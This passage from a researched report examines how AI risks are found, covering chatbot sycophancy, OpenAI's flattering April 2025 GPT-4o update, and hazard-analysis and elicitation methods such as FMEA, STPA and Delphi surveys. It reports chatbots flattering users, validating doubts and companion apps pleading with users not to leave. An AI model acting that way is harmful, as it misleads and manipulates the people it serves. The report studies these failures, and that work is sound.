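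Sharma and colleagues found that flattering agreement was the most common way conversations with Claude came to risk giving users false beliefs. Outright invention was rare, so someone looking for a chatbot that deceives people would also be looking for the wrong thing. Typically the users looked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and they seldom questioned what Claude told them. It can be hard to tell whether the user or Claude is steering such a conversation.

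Readers of a transcript can also seldom tell whether the user's beliefs or choices have changed for the worse, so it is debatable whether sycophancy is manipulation. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. They therefore mostly measured whether a conversation could override the user's own values, not whether it did. A crash or a leaked password is much easier to recognise as a fault, because nobody needs to know anything about the user's life to spot it.

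### Approval shapes the model

Developers commonly train chatbots by having the model write responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score can combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. If users like agreement, that last signal will reward it.

Suppose a model can give either a candid response or a flattering one. In this invented example, the developer's main signal scores the candid response at 0.7 and the flattering one at 0.5, while a signal from user ratings scores them at 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid response scores 0.7 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.3*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.4. Below that weight training favours candour, and above it training favours flattery. Now suppose user ratings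 start with no weight and two separate changes each add 0.25. Neither change makes the model flattering when tested alone, but together they raise the weight to 0.5, so training favours flattery.

There is some evidence that ratings work this way. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude users rated responses, conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions got more approval than average. This is only a correlation, and people who treat a chatbot as a guru may approve of whatever it writes. But Cheng and colleagues assigned people to chatbots at random and also found a preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that imitates human ratings for use in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes gave a higher rating to the response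 that was more likely to override the user's judgement.

Companies also use approval to check whether a new model is ready for release, so the same preference can create the hazard in training and then hide it in testing. This seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has published two accounts of what followed, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. According to the later account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

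The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

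Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. The company then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not been looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. But no test before release measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on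 chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI then released the model despite the unease of a few testers, because the numbers were good and the trial users had liked it. The company now calls this the wrong decision. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

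In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It promised to train the model away from sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let users choose among personalities, though that choice seems unlikely to help someone who enjoys the flattery. In its second account, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let some volunteers try new models early, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements and even when user trials look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

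Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither gives test scores or approval rates, so readers can't tell how large the change was or how much of it came from the thumbs-up signal. Still, a company has little reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own experts.

OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update within days, but a sudden change in a familiar product is much easier to notice than a steady level of flattery. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, well before that update. The 11 models in their study still sided with about half of the people whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, and few people had complained about that.

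### Testing the effect on people

Ibrahim and colleagues propose "interactive evaluations," which follow a conversation over many turns, measure its effect on the user, or both. A tester starts with a realistic situation, defined by what the user wants and how they use the system. Someone who delegates a whole task to a chatbot runs different risks from someone who chats with it to pass the time. The tester then sets out a chain of causes to check. For example, a warm and personal style might lead users to trust a chatbot more, which might lead them to postpone seeing a doctor.

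Such a test measures changes in a person. Testers can ask users about their feelings and beliefs, for instance with an existing questionnaire on how much people regret a decision. They can also record what users do, such as whether they follow the chatbot's advice on a donation or reveal personal information when it asks. Conventional tests can detect manipulative language in a reply, but testers need these measurements to tell whether it worked.

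Every way of involving people has drawbacks. Chat logs show real behaviour on a large scale, but companies rarely share them, and it is hard to work out cause and effect from them. Controlled experiments can establish causes, but they cost more and take place in artificial settings. Simulated users are cheap, and a tester can expose them to things that would be unethical to try on a vulnerable person. But a language model that plays a lonely teenager may not behave like one, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that such simulations reduce marginalised groups to stereotypes.

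The strongest recent studies share some of these drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations but couldn't follow the users afterwards. The experiments on flattery and on farewells could show cause and effect, but only for brief exchanges. None of these studies measured whether people were worse off months later.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so nobody could run a study of several months before each one. Ibrahim and colleagues propose using quick automated tests to look for a behaviour once an experiment with people has shown that it causes harm. After the companion experiments, for instance, a developer could have a program say goodbye to each new version a few hundred times and count the replies that try to keep the user from leaving. Such a test depends on the quality of the experiment behind it, and it won't find a tactic that nobody has studied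 yet.

### Named, but seldom decisive

Lists of AI risks have included manipulation for years, so one might object that it is hardly a blind spot. Weidinger and colleagues listed it in their 2023 taxonomy, and the MIT repository covers it in several places. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the Act, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The code's definition of harmful manipulation mentions influence that takes place over many exchanges and people who can't detect the influence.

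The objection is right that manipulation has been named as a hazard in general terms. A developer could not plausibly claim today that nobody had warned of chatbots that flatter their users or make them dependent. But specific forms of manipulation can still go unnamed, as the farewell tactics apparently did until 2025.

However, the rules fit everyday cases poorly. The AI Act's ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A message that keeps someone chatting for another minute and a half would probably not qualify, even if the user gets it every night. The code covers large-scale strategic distortion of people's beliefs and behaviour, which is an awkward description of an overly agreeable chatbot. It also applies only to the most capable general-purpose models, so a companion app that runs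 on a smaller one can fall outside it.

Company frameworks have a similar bias towards deliberate misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that trigger extra precautions under its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage policies and Model Spec. There are reasonable arguments for this, since a framework for catastrophes may be the wrong place to deal with flattery. But it leaves the ordinary release process to stop a flattering model, and that process did not stop the GPT-4o update later that month.

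Testing has improved since then. The system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 includes results on sycophancy, and in October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. Researchers have also published the methods behind the studies of Claude, companion apps and one-sided advice, so other developers can use them. The main gaps now are tests that follow ordinary people for longer than a single session and tests of the many smaller apps whose makers publish nothing.

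Acting on test results is the weakest point. A test for sycophancy changes little unless a bad score can delay a release that users like. OpenAI has promised to allow such delays, but the company decides each time what is bad enough. Anthropic's researchers found that a preference model didn't reliably discourage responses that override users' judgement, but no one is obliged to retrain it because of that finding. Companion apps have a worse incentive, because the most effective farewell tactic increases use without increasing complaints. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market is unlikely to correct this and that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release. Auditors would also need to decide how much flattery is too much, which neither the experiments nor the rules have settled.

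## Do structured hazard-analysis methods find more?

A developer can't test how a chatbot responds to a goodbye until someone realises that something could go wrong there. Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants look for such problems by asking the same set of questions about every part of a design, rather than relying on inspiration. Several researchers have proposed doing the same for AI.

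Among the structured methods, FMEA starts from components that might fail, HAZOP from what the designers intended, and STPA from what people could lose. The starting point matters for a hazard such as a chatbot that manipulates its users while working as designed, because no component has failed. Evidence from building sites suggests that prompts help people notice hazards. For AI, nobody seems to have measured whether teams using one of these methods find more hazards than teams without one.

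### FMEA: what could break?

Engineers used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power plants. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. Analysts list what each component should do and how it could fail to do it. They give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe its effect would be, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. They then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

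Two rows for a companion app might look like this, with invented scores.

| Component and function | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: recalls facts about the user | Recalls facts from someone else's account | A stranger learns private information | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |
| Filter: blocks encouragement of self-harm | Lets such a message through | A user in crisis may act on it | 10 | 3 | 5 | 150 |

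The team would therefore work on the filter first. (A high detection score has to mean that a failure is hard to catch. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, which would push the best-hidden failures down the list.)

The pleading doesn't appear in this table because the component that writes replies is supposed to produce engaging messages in character, and it does so when it begs a user to stay. Flattery is missing for the same reason. A voice-cloning tool's perfect imitation of someone's daughter wouldn't appear either, since its developers wanted perfect imitations.

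The team could include the pleading by giving the same component another function, such as "lets the user end the conversation". The pleading would then count as a frequent failure. It might score only 3 for severity, but 9 for occurrence and 8 for detection, because no existing test includes a user saying goodbye. Its priority number would then be 216, higher than that of the self-harm message, a ranking few people would think sensible. An FMEA can therefore rank the pleading high, perhaps too high, but only once someone has noticed that letting people leave is one of the app's functions.

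### HAZOP: what if it does something else?

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team writes down what part of a system should do and then looks for ways the part could deviate from that. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to features of the system and considers the causes and consequences of each deviation.

Suppose the intention is that when a user says goodbye, the companion gives a friendly farewell and the conversation ends.

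| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The companion doesn't reply | The user feels snubbed or thinks the app has crashed |
| More | It shows more affection than intended | It tells the user that it needs them, and they feel guilty about leaving |
| Less | It shows less affection than intended | A lonely user feels rejected |
| Other than | It replies with something other than a farewell | It hints at a secret, and the user stays to hear it |

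The rows for "more" and "other than" describe tactics that the companion audit found, and neither requires a component to break. The table is easy to fill in after reading the audit, but a team in 2024 might have written "too affectionate" without examining it further.

A HAZOP also depends on what the team thinks the product is for. If the product manager writes that the companion should keep users talking, then under the guide word "other than" the team would flag a companion that lets users leave, and would count pleading with them to stay as correct operation. The team could also miss gradual dependence if it considers only single replies and doesn't apply "more" to something like hours of use per week. To catch flattery, it would first have to decide how much agreement it intended, which few developers have done.

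### STPA: who controls what?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, began developing system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s. She argued that accidents in complex systems often happen because parts that work properly interact badly. Analysts using STPA therefore look at how people, organisations and machines control one another and what feedback each receives.

The analysts begin with losses, meaning anything of value that someone could lose. For the companion app, these might be the user's wellbeing, the user's privacy and the company's reputation. They then describe hazards that could lead to these losses, such as the companion pressing users to continue after they have decided to stop.

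Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The company controls the model through training, instructions and release decisions, and gets back ratings, session lengths and subscription figures. The model influences the user through its messages, and the user influences the model by typing or closing the app. The diagram shows that the company gets no feedback on whether users are losing sleep or seeing less of their friends.

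In the third step, the analysts look for circumstances in which giving, withholding, mistiming or prolonging each control action would be harmful. One control action here is an invitation to keep talking.

| The invitation is | Harmful case |
|---|---|
| Given | The user has said goodbye and needs to sleep |
| Withheld | The user's goodbye hints at suicide, and the companion just says good night |
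| Mistimed | The companion saves something interesting until the user is about to leave |
| Prolonged | The companion asks again after a second and third goodbye |

Failing to ask someone to stay is the easiest of these to overlook, and it shows why a simple ban on asking people to stay could be dangerous.

Finally, the analysts work out how each harmful case could come about. The model may have learned to plead from romantic fiction, or from users who rated pleading highly. Managers may believe that long sessions mean happy users, and get no feedback that could correct this belief. Each explanation suggests a requirement, such as accepting a goodbye unless there are signs of a crisis, or regularly surveying a sample of users about their sleep and friendships.

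The same questions work for sycophancy. Agreeing with someone once is usually harmless, but agreeing through 30 exchanges about a growing conspiracy theory is not. The word "prolonged" helps analysts notice that difference, but they would still have to find out how long is too long.

STPA can therefore identify manipulation by a chatbot that works as designed, but only if analysts include the user in the diagram and harm to the user's wellbeing in the list of losses. A diagram that shows only the model and its training data omits the person being manipulated. If analysts list lost revenue but not lost wellbeing, they would classify a companion chatbot as hazardous when it lets users leave.

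### Two analyses of one braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, tried both methods on a car system that warns of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. Another, who had not looked at those results, used FMEA with the same documents and took about as long. The first researcher found 22 hazards and the second found 21.

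The STPA and the FMEA each found many hazards that the other missed. The paper's text mentions nine hazards that only the STPA identified, but its full list has 11, along with eight that only the FMEA identified and 11 that both did. Of these 30 hazards, the STPA covered 73% and the FMEA 63%. STPA's small advantage might not come from the method, because each method had a single analyst, and two people using STPA might have produced lists that differed just as much.

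The kinds of hazard were also similar. The FMEA found many software errors, although advocates of STPA had written that older methods can't find them. The STPA's clearest advantage was a more detailed account of causes, such as delayed or corrupted signals. Only the FMEA produced scores, because STPA has no step for rating severity and likelihood together. But a low score can lead people to overlook a hazard that has already been found. An attacker who impersonates a sensor scored only 15 out of 125, despite the maximum severity, because the researcher considered it very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues give this as an example of a misleading score.

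Neither analysis found any human errors, perhaps because the system involves little human input, as Sulaman and colleagues suggest. But a driver has to respond to the warning and can override the automatic braking. The paper's diagram shows cameras, controllers and brakes, but no driver. One plausible hazard is that drivers pay less attention because they expect the car to brake, much as people can rely too heavily on a chatbot.

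*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) used more analysts, though less experienced ones. The researchers divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to combinations of causes. They applied each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or a collision warning for aircraft). The students listed requirements that the software must meet to be safe, and the researchers sorted these into types such as missing input and wrong output. On average, the STPA reports covered 70% of the types that came up, the FMEA reports 63% and the fault trees 40%.

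The difference between STPA and FMEA is again small, and each average comes from only three reports. The paper's other measure, recall, favours STPA more strongly, at 44% compared with 33% for FMEA and 23% for fault trees. But these shares add up to 100%. Unless every group listed different requirements, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner must have counted duplicates separately, so the figures show how long each list was, not how much of a common list each group found. The STPA groups also worked for longer, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA. The limit was two hours, so some STPA groups may have run out of time.

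Other comparisons are more favorable to STPA. One analysis of an air traffic procedure found 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA came from people who had introduced STPA or helped develop it. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favors STPA over an older method called functional hazard analysis.

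A simpler tool may be enough to find some hazards that arise when people interact with machines. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre that compared FMEA with "misuse cases", which are short accounts of how someone could use a system wrongly. Misuse cases were better than FMEA for finding failures in how users interact with a system, but worse for finding failures inside it.

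### Prompts on building sites

Comparing one method with another can't show whether either is better than thinking hard. Research on construction workers comes closer to testing this, because it measures the same people before and after receiving help. According to *Empirical measurement and improvement of hazard recognition skill* (2017), experiments have found that workers typically fail to identify and manage more than 55% of the hazards in their immediate surroundings. The paper covers three attempts to improve workers' hazard recognition, with 103 workers and more than 3,000 hours of observation.

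One approach gives workers a list of energy sources as a memory aid. Most physical injuries happen when some form of energy reaches the body, so workers go through gravity, motion, electricity, pressure and so on, instead of asking themselves what looks dangerous. *Enhancing Construction Hazard Recognition and Communication with Energy-Based Cognitive Mnemonics* (2013) tested these prompts with a multiple-baseline design, in which researchers first observe several crews and then introduce the change to each crew at a different time. If each crew improves only after its own start date, a change in the weather or a recent accident is unlikely to be the reason.

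The crews recognised a larger share of hazards once they had the prompts. But they also received a tool for improving their safety meetings, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

Adding a formal analysis doesn't necessarily help, though. Many construction firms use job hazard analyses, in which a team breaks a job into steps and lists the dangers of each. Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*, write that neither these analyses nor safety training has solved the industry's problem with hazard recognition. They suspect that the designers of these measures didn't properly understand why workers miss hazards.

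The energy prompts probably work by reminding people of hazards they would recognise anyway. Prompts might help with AI too, since the Waso survey suggested that people recognise some failures they rarely think of on their own. A short list of energy sources covers most physical injuries, but nobody has an equivalent list for manipulation. The six kinds of pressure in the companion audit could serve as prompts, but they cover only what happens when a user says goodbye.

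### What happened when people tried this on AI

Rismani and colleagues also interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Each interviewee heard a five-minute introduction to each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewees then discussed how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed.

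Interviewees liked the structure because their own practices were often improvised. Several appreciated that an STPA starts with people and what they value. They were less happy that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. One ethicist worried that a control diagram would replace social relationships with inadequate "proxies for social phenomena". Interviewees also wanted to know how far to protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society. For a companion app, the answer could determine whether pleading counts as a harmful effect.

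The interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering and only about ten minutes to discuss each method. The interviews therefore show what might attract practitioners to a method or deter them from using it, but not how many hazards they would find with it.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA in full to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. From this experience they wrote a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

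PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but adapts them. The losses it covers include poor performance and social harms, such as lost privacy, as well as death and damage. In its diagrams, the same component can play different roles. For example, the sepsis alarm advises doctors if they are free to ignore it, but controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. PHASE also covers hazards that appear when a model changes after its safeguards are in place, as with the GPT-4o update.

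Some of the hazards in these analyses would be hard to find by testing a model alone. The sepsis model could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a baby's death if a doctor misunderstood the alarm. For the image generators, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon identified 47 potentially unsafe control actions: 22 in preparing the data, 16 in combining the models into a product and 9 in using it. Many involved poor coordination between the product and ethics teams. In one scenario, the ethics team delivers new filters too late, and the product launches with outdated ones.

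The storyboard analysis also shows that analysts can find a hazard and still leave out the person it harms. One of its hazards is that the finished video spreads false and harmful information. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon link this to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. Their list of six losses, based on the values of artists, software engineers and responsible-AI staff, does not include deception of the viewer, even though the viewer appears in the diagram.

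A company could make a similar mistake with a companion app. The PHASE guideline gives "loss of user engagement" as an example of a performance loss. If a company adopted that example and overlooked users' wellbeing, its analysts could follow every step correctly and still recommend that the app plead more with users to keep them engaged.

PHASE is still largely untested. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors and outside experts checked them. Students on a graduate course also tried the guideline, and their feedback helped improve it, but the paper doesn't compare their lists of hazards with those of people who worked without it.

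### What the official guidance recommends

Ziosi and colleagues cite IEC 31010, a 2019 international standard that offers a range of optional methods, including FMEA, HAZOP and a quicker "what if" technique. They do not list STPA among the techniques for identifying sources of AI risk. They warn that the most advanced AI systems are complex and have many uses, which can strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, predictable systems.

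Recent guidance on general-purpose AI tends to give more detail on where risks come from than on how to search for them. The American standards institute NIST, in its profile for generative AI, identifies human behaviour and interaction with AI as important sources of risk. In European guidance, the sources include a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the circumstances in which people use it. Ziosi and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has a different purpose from a technical standard, as an example of work that maps the existing consensus on risks and practices.

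Companies' safety frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies, and less systematically address how and where people use it. A developer can therefore follow its framework carefully without drawing a diagram that includes the user. Ziosi and colleagues say that a list of identified risks should also record the scope, assumptions and methods behind it, which would at least let an outsider see that the analysis left out the user.

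### Cost, judgement and missing losses

Many of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed doubted that technology companies would make the effort. One product manager thought they would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and dramatically change their incentives. The PHASE case studies took a lot of work. The insulin analysis involved monthly meetings with researchers for eight months, and the image-generator analysis drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A HAZOP usually needs a team of five or six. A company that updates its chatbot every few months could hardly redo the whole analysis each time.

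But companies can keep the diagram and revise only the parts that have changed. Advocates of STPA add that analysts can stop tracing causes once they have found an effective safeguard, while an FMEA team goes through every possible failure. For a first attempt, PHASE recommends a diagram with only three or four elements, about the size of the companion example. Language models might also reduce the work by drafting parts of the analysis.

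The results also depend on who does the analysis. In the braking study, two experienced researchers working from the same documents agreed on only 11 of 30 hazards. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon accept this limitation and recommend that several people with different backgrounds compare their lists. This could help a good deal, because the combined list for the braking system was 36% longer than the STPA list alone. It will help less if all the analysts work for the same company and share its view of what the product is for.

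General-purpose chatbots are harder to analyse because people use them for almost anything. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest analysing a specific use, such as making a storyboard, since "use of the demo" is too vague to show who could prevent a hazard. This works well for a companion app, which has a fairly narrow purpose, but for ChatGPT or Claude somebody has to choose which uses to analyse. A team that picked coding, homework and travel planning would not examine what happens when a user wants the chatbot to confirm that the neighbours are spying on them.

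For manipulation, the most serious weakness is that analysts may not list the relevant loss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon reply that no method can force people to be thorough, but that writing down the losses first makes omissions visible and lets others challenge them. They advise analysts to consult regulations, existing lists of harms and the values of everyone affected. They also recommend listing four to six losses and never more than ten, so analysts will have to leave some out. Whether a company keeps damage to the user's friendships on the list may depend on whether anyone outside the company sees it.

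## Whom should one ask, and how?

A hazard analysis covers only the losses that somebody on the team thinks of. To find more, a company can ask more people or ask the same people differently. Both are part of elicitation design, the choice of whom to ask about hazards, what to show them and how to phrase the question. The maker of a companion app could call six engineers to a meeting, send 200 experts a list of risks to rate, or write to people who have deleted the app. These approaches would probably produce quite different lists, since in *Particip-AI* the same people named different harms when only the question changed.

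### Writing alone before talking

Many teams start with a group brainstorm. To find out how well this works, psychologists compare a real group with a "nominal" one, in which the same number of people work alone and the researchers pool their ideas, counting duplicates once. If four people each list ten hazards and 15 of the 40 are repeats, the nominal group has found 25. Four people in a meeting usually don't find more than that.

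Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to test three possible reasons why groups produce less than people working alone. The first was that people in groups leave the work to others. Participants produced more when they expected the researchers to assess them individually, but groups still did much worse than people working alone. The second was fear of what others will think. This fear reduced the output of people working alone, but a further experiment gave no sign that it hurt groups more. The third was production blocking, which means that group members have to take turns talking. When Diehl and Stroebe manipulated blocking directly, it accounted for most of the loss.

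In a 30-minute meeting of six people, each has an average of five minutes to talk. While one engineer describes a data leak, the other five have to wait, and may forget their own ideas or decide that those ideas no longer matter. Waiting also seems to interrupt thinking. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx simulated these waits for people at computer terminals and found that long delays disrupted how they organised their ideas.

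A simple remedy is for everyone to write a list before the meeting, so nobody has to wait. A meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), also called *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found that real groups generally had fewer and worse ideas than nominal groups, whose members work alone and then pool their ideas. The loss was larger when people spoke their ideas onto tape than when they wrote them down. Offner and colleagues (1996) found that groups with a facilitator did about as well as nominal groups, whereas recording ideas on a flip chart made no difference. But Stroebe and Diehl reviewed such remedies and concluded that even the best ones only raised people in groups to the level they would have reached alone. They suggest that brainstorming stays popular because of an "illusion of group effectivity".

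None of these experiments was about AI, but turn-taking presumably works the same way whatever the topic. Writing first helps with hazards that someone in the room has thought of but would not have mentioned. It won't help if none of the engineers has spent an evening using a companion app, because all six private lists may leave out the pleading. Talking afterwards is still useful, because somebody has to notice that "gets clingy" and "discourages the user from ending the session" describe the same behaviour.

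### Imagining that it has already gone wrong

People may also write longer lists if they treat the failure as certain. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events, presenting some as certain and others as possible. People gave more reasons for the certain ones, and whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, relies on this effect. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that it has failed, and each member privately writes down why.

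Popular accounts often say that this makes people 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome. The experiment only weakly supports that claim, because it measured the reasons people gave, and a longer list of reasons isn't necessarily more accurate.

The results of a premortem also depend on what the leader counts as failure. A team told only that the companion app "has failed" will probably write about lost subscribers or a security breach. If the leader says instead that the app's regular users have fewer friends than they did a year ago, somebody may write that the chatbot makes users feel guilty about going out. But a leader who describes the failure this way has already thought of the harm. The premortem is therefore most promising for hazards that people have named too vaguely to test, since participants have to explain how the harm came about.

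### Rating a closed list

Experts can work through a list of risks instead of coming up with their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave 272 AI experts from 37 countries the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

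A Delphi study avoids some of the problems of meetings because participants don't have to wait for a turn to speak and don't know which opinions come from prominent experts. They can also learn from each other. One expert first rated the education sector as minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents, then changed the rating to highly vulnerable after reading the others' comments.

The study ranked dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks over five years, each with an average score of 3.49 out of 5. A government with a limited budget can use such a ranking. But the experts had no way to add a 25th risk, so the study could hardly discover one. Saeri and colleagues chose the MIT list partly because they needed confidence that it represented the full range of risks, so they assumed good coverage and did not test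 it.

The experts' written comments show that they had more specific hazards in mind. One described people falling in love with the "sexbot avatars" of companies and foreign states, which could then extract information from them or sway their views. This describes manipulation by a companion chatbot fairly precisely. But the expert wrote it under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", a category that also includes election propaganda and spying, so the ranking doesn't show that anyone raised it.

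An open first round, in which experts list risks before they see any, could have revealed risks missing from the list of 24. It would also have lengthened an already long survey, in which the experts rated severity in two scenarios and the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries. Leaving out that round was reasonable for a study meant to set priorities. It becomes a problem only if readers assume the 24 risks are all that the 272 experts could think of.

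### What the severity scale could not hold

The experts rated severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, with examples for ten areas of harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the study, lists the areas: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. The list does not include psychological harm. One expert gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of causing severe harm, partly because dependence on chatbots for emotional support might lead to more suicides. The scale covers deaths, but if a user loses sleep and friends without losing money or rights, the harm fits none of the ten areas well.

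This may help explain an odd result for overreliance, the category that includes emotional dependence on AI. It ranked eighth when all the experts picked up to three risks that worried them most, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the scale did not capture, or that some risks were more salient to people outside their own field. The raters also differed, since everyone could pick overreliance as a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise in it, at most 111 people, rated its severity.

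The scale distorted the ratings for AI welfare even more. This category covers the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of the ten areas allowed for harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which they found difficult. They also disagreed about whose harm they were rating, so averaging their answers makes little sense. One expert thought it extremely unlikely that AI systems could suffer, but feared that if they could, the suffering might far exceed that of all factory farming. Another was more worried that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems could suffer. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warn that its low ratings don't mean the experts thought it unimportant.

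Even the money column confused one expert, who wrote that AI scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale put that threshold at $100 billion.

### Who was on the panel

Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 91 were from North America and 76 from Europe. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities and nine at companies that build the most advanced AI. About 68% of the panel were men.

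Since experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, some of the 24 severity ratings may include nobody from Africa. The panel is therefore a poor source on hazards that depend on local languages or institutions. The shortage of people from AI companies also matters, because those companies hold the conversation logs that would show how often a chatbot flatters or pleads. A larger panel with the same make-up would give more precise averages but do little to fill either gap.

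### Scenarios with a list attached

A scenario can make an abstract risk easier to picture. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) wrote short stories about five ways in which bias enters an AI system, such as unrepresentative training data. They wrote a version of each story for medical diagnosis and another for hiring, and told each version from the position of four parties, such as a patient, a disadvantaged group of patients, the developer and the hospital, which made 40 scenarios. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students each read two scenarios and picked up to two harms from a closed list.

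With a list or a blank page, people can name a cause and a harm without connecting them. This design addresses that problem. If readers link unrepresentative data to lost services for one group of patients, a developer knows which data to fix. The method is less suited to finding new hazards. Tantalaki and colleagues left harms to society as a whole off their list because they considered them too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions. Every scenario also starts from a bias, so a chatbot that pleads equally with everyone would never come up.

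The students, mostly computer scientists aged 18 to 25, imagined being patients or hospital managers. They may have guessed well, but this is not the same as asking patients.

*ECHO* also shows how a summary can lose a hazard that someone has noticed. The 251 students each read two scenarios, and each scenario had about a dozen readers. The compact results keep a harm if at least half of a scenario's readers picked it, or the top choices if no harm reached half. If seven of 12 readers chose loss of services and four chose loss of privacy, the compact results would omit loss of privacy. Tantalaki and colleagues also provide a full version with every count, which is better for finding blind spots because it includes hazards that only one reader noticed.

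### Asking people who have been through it

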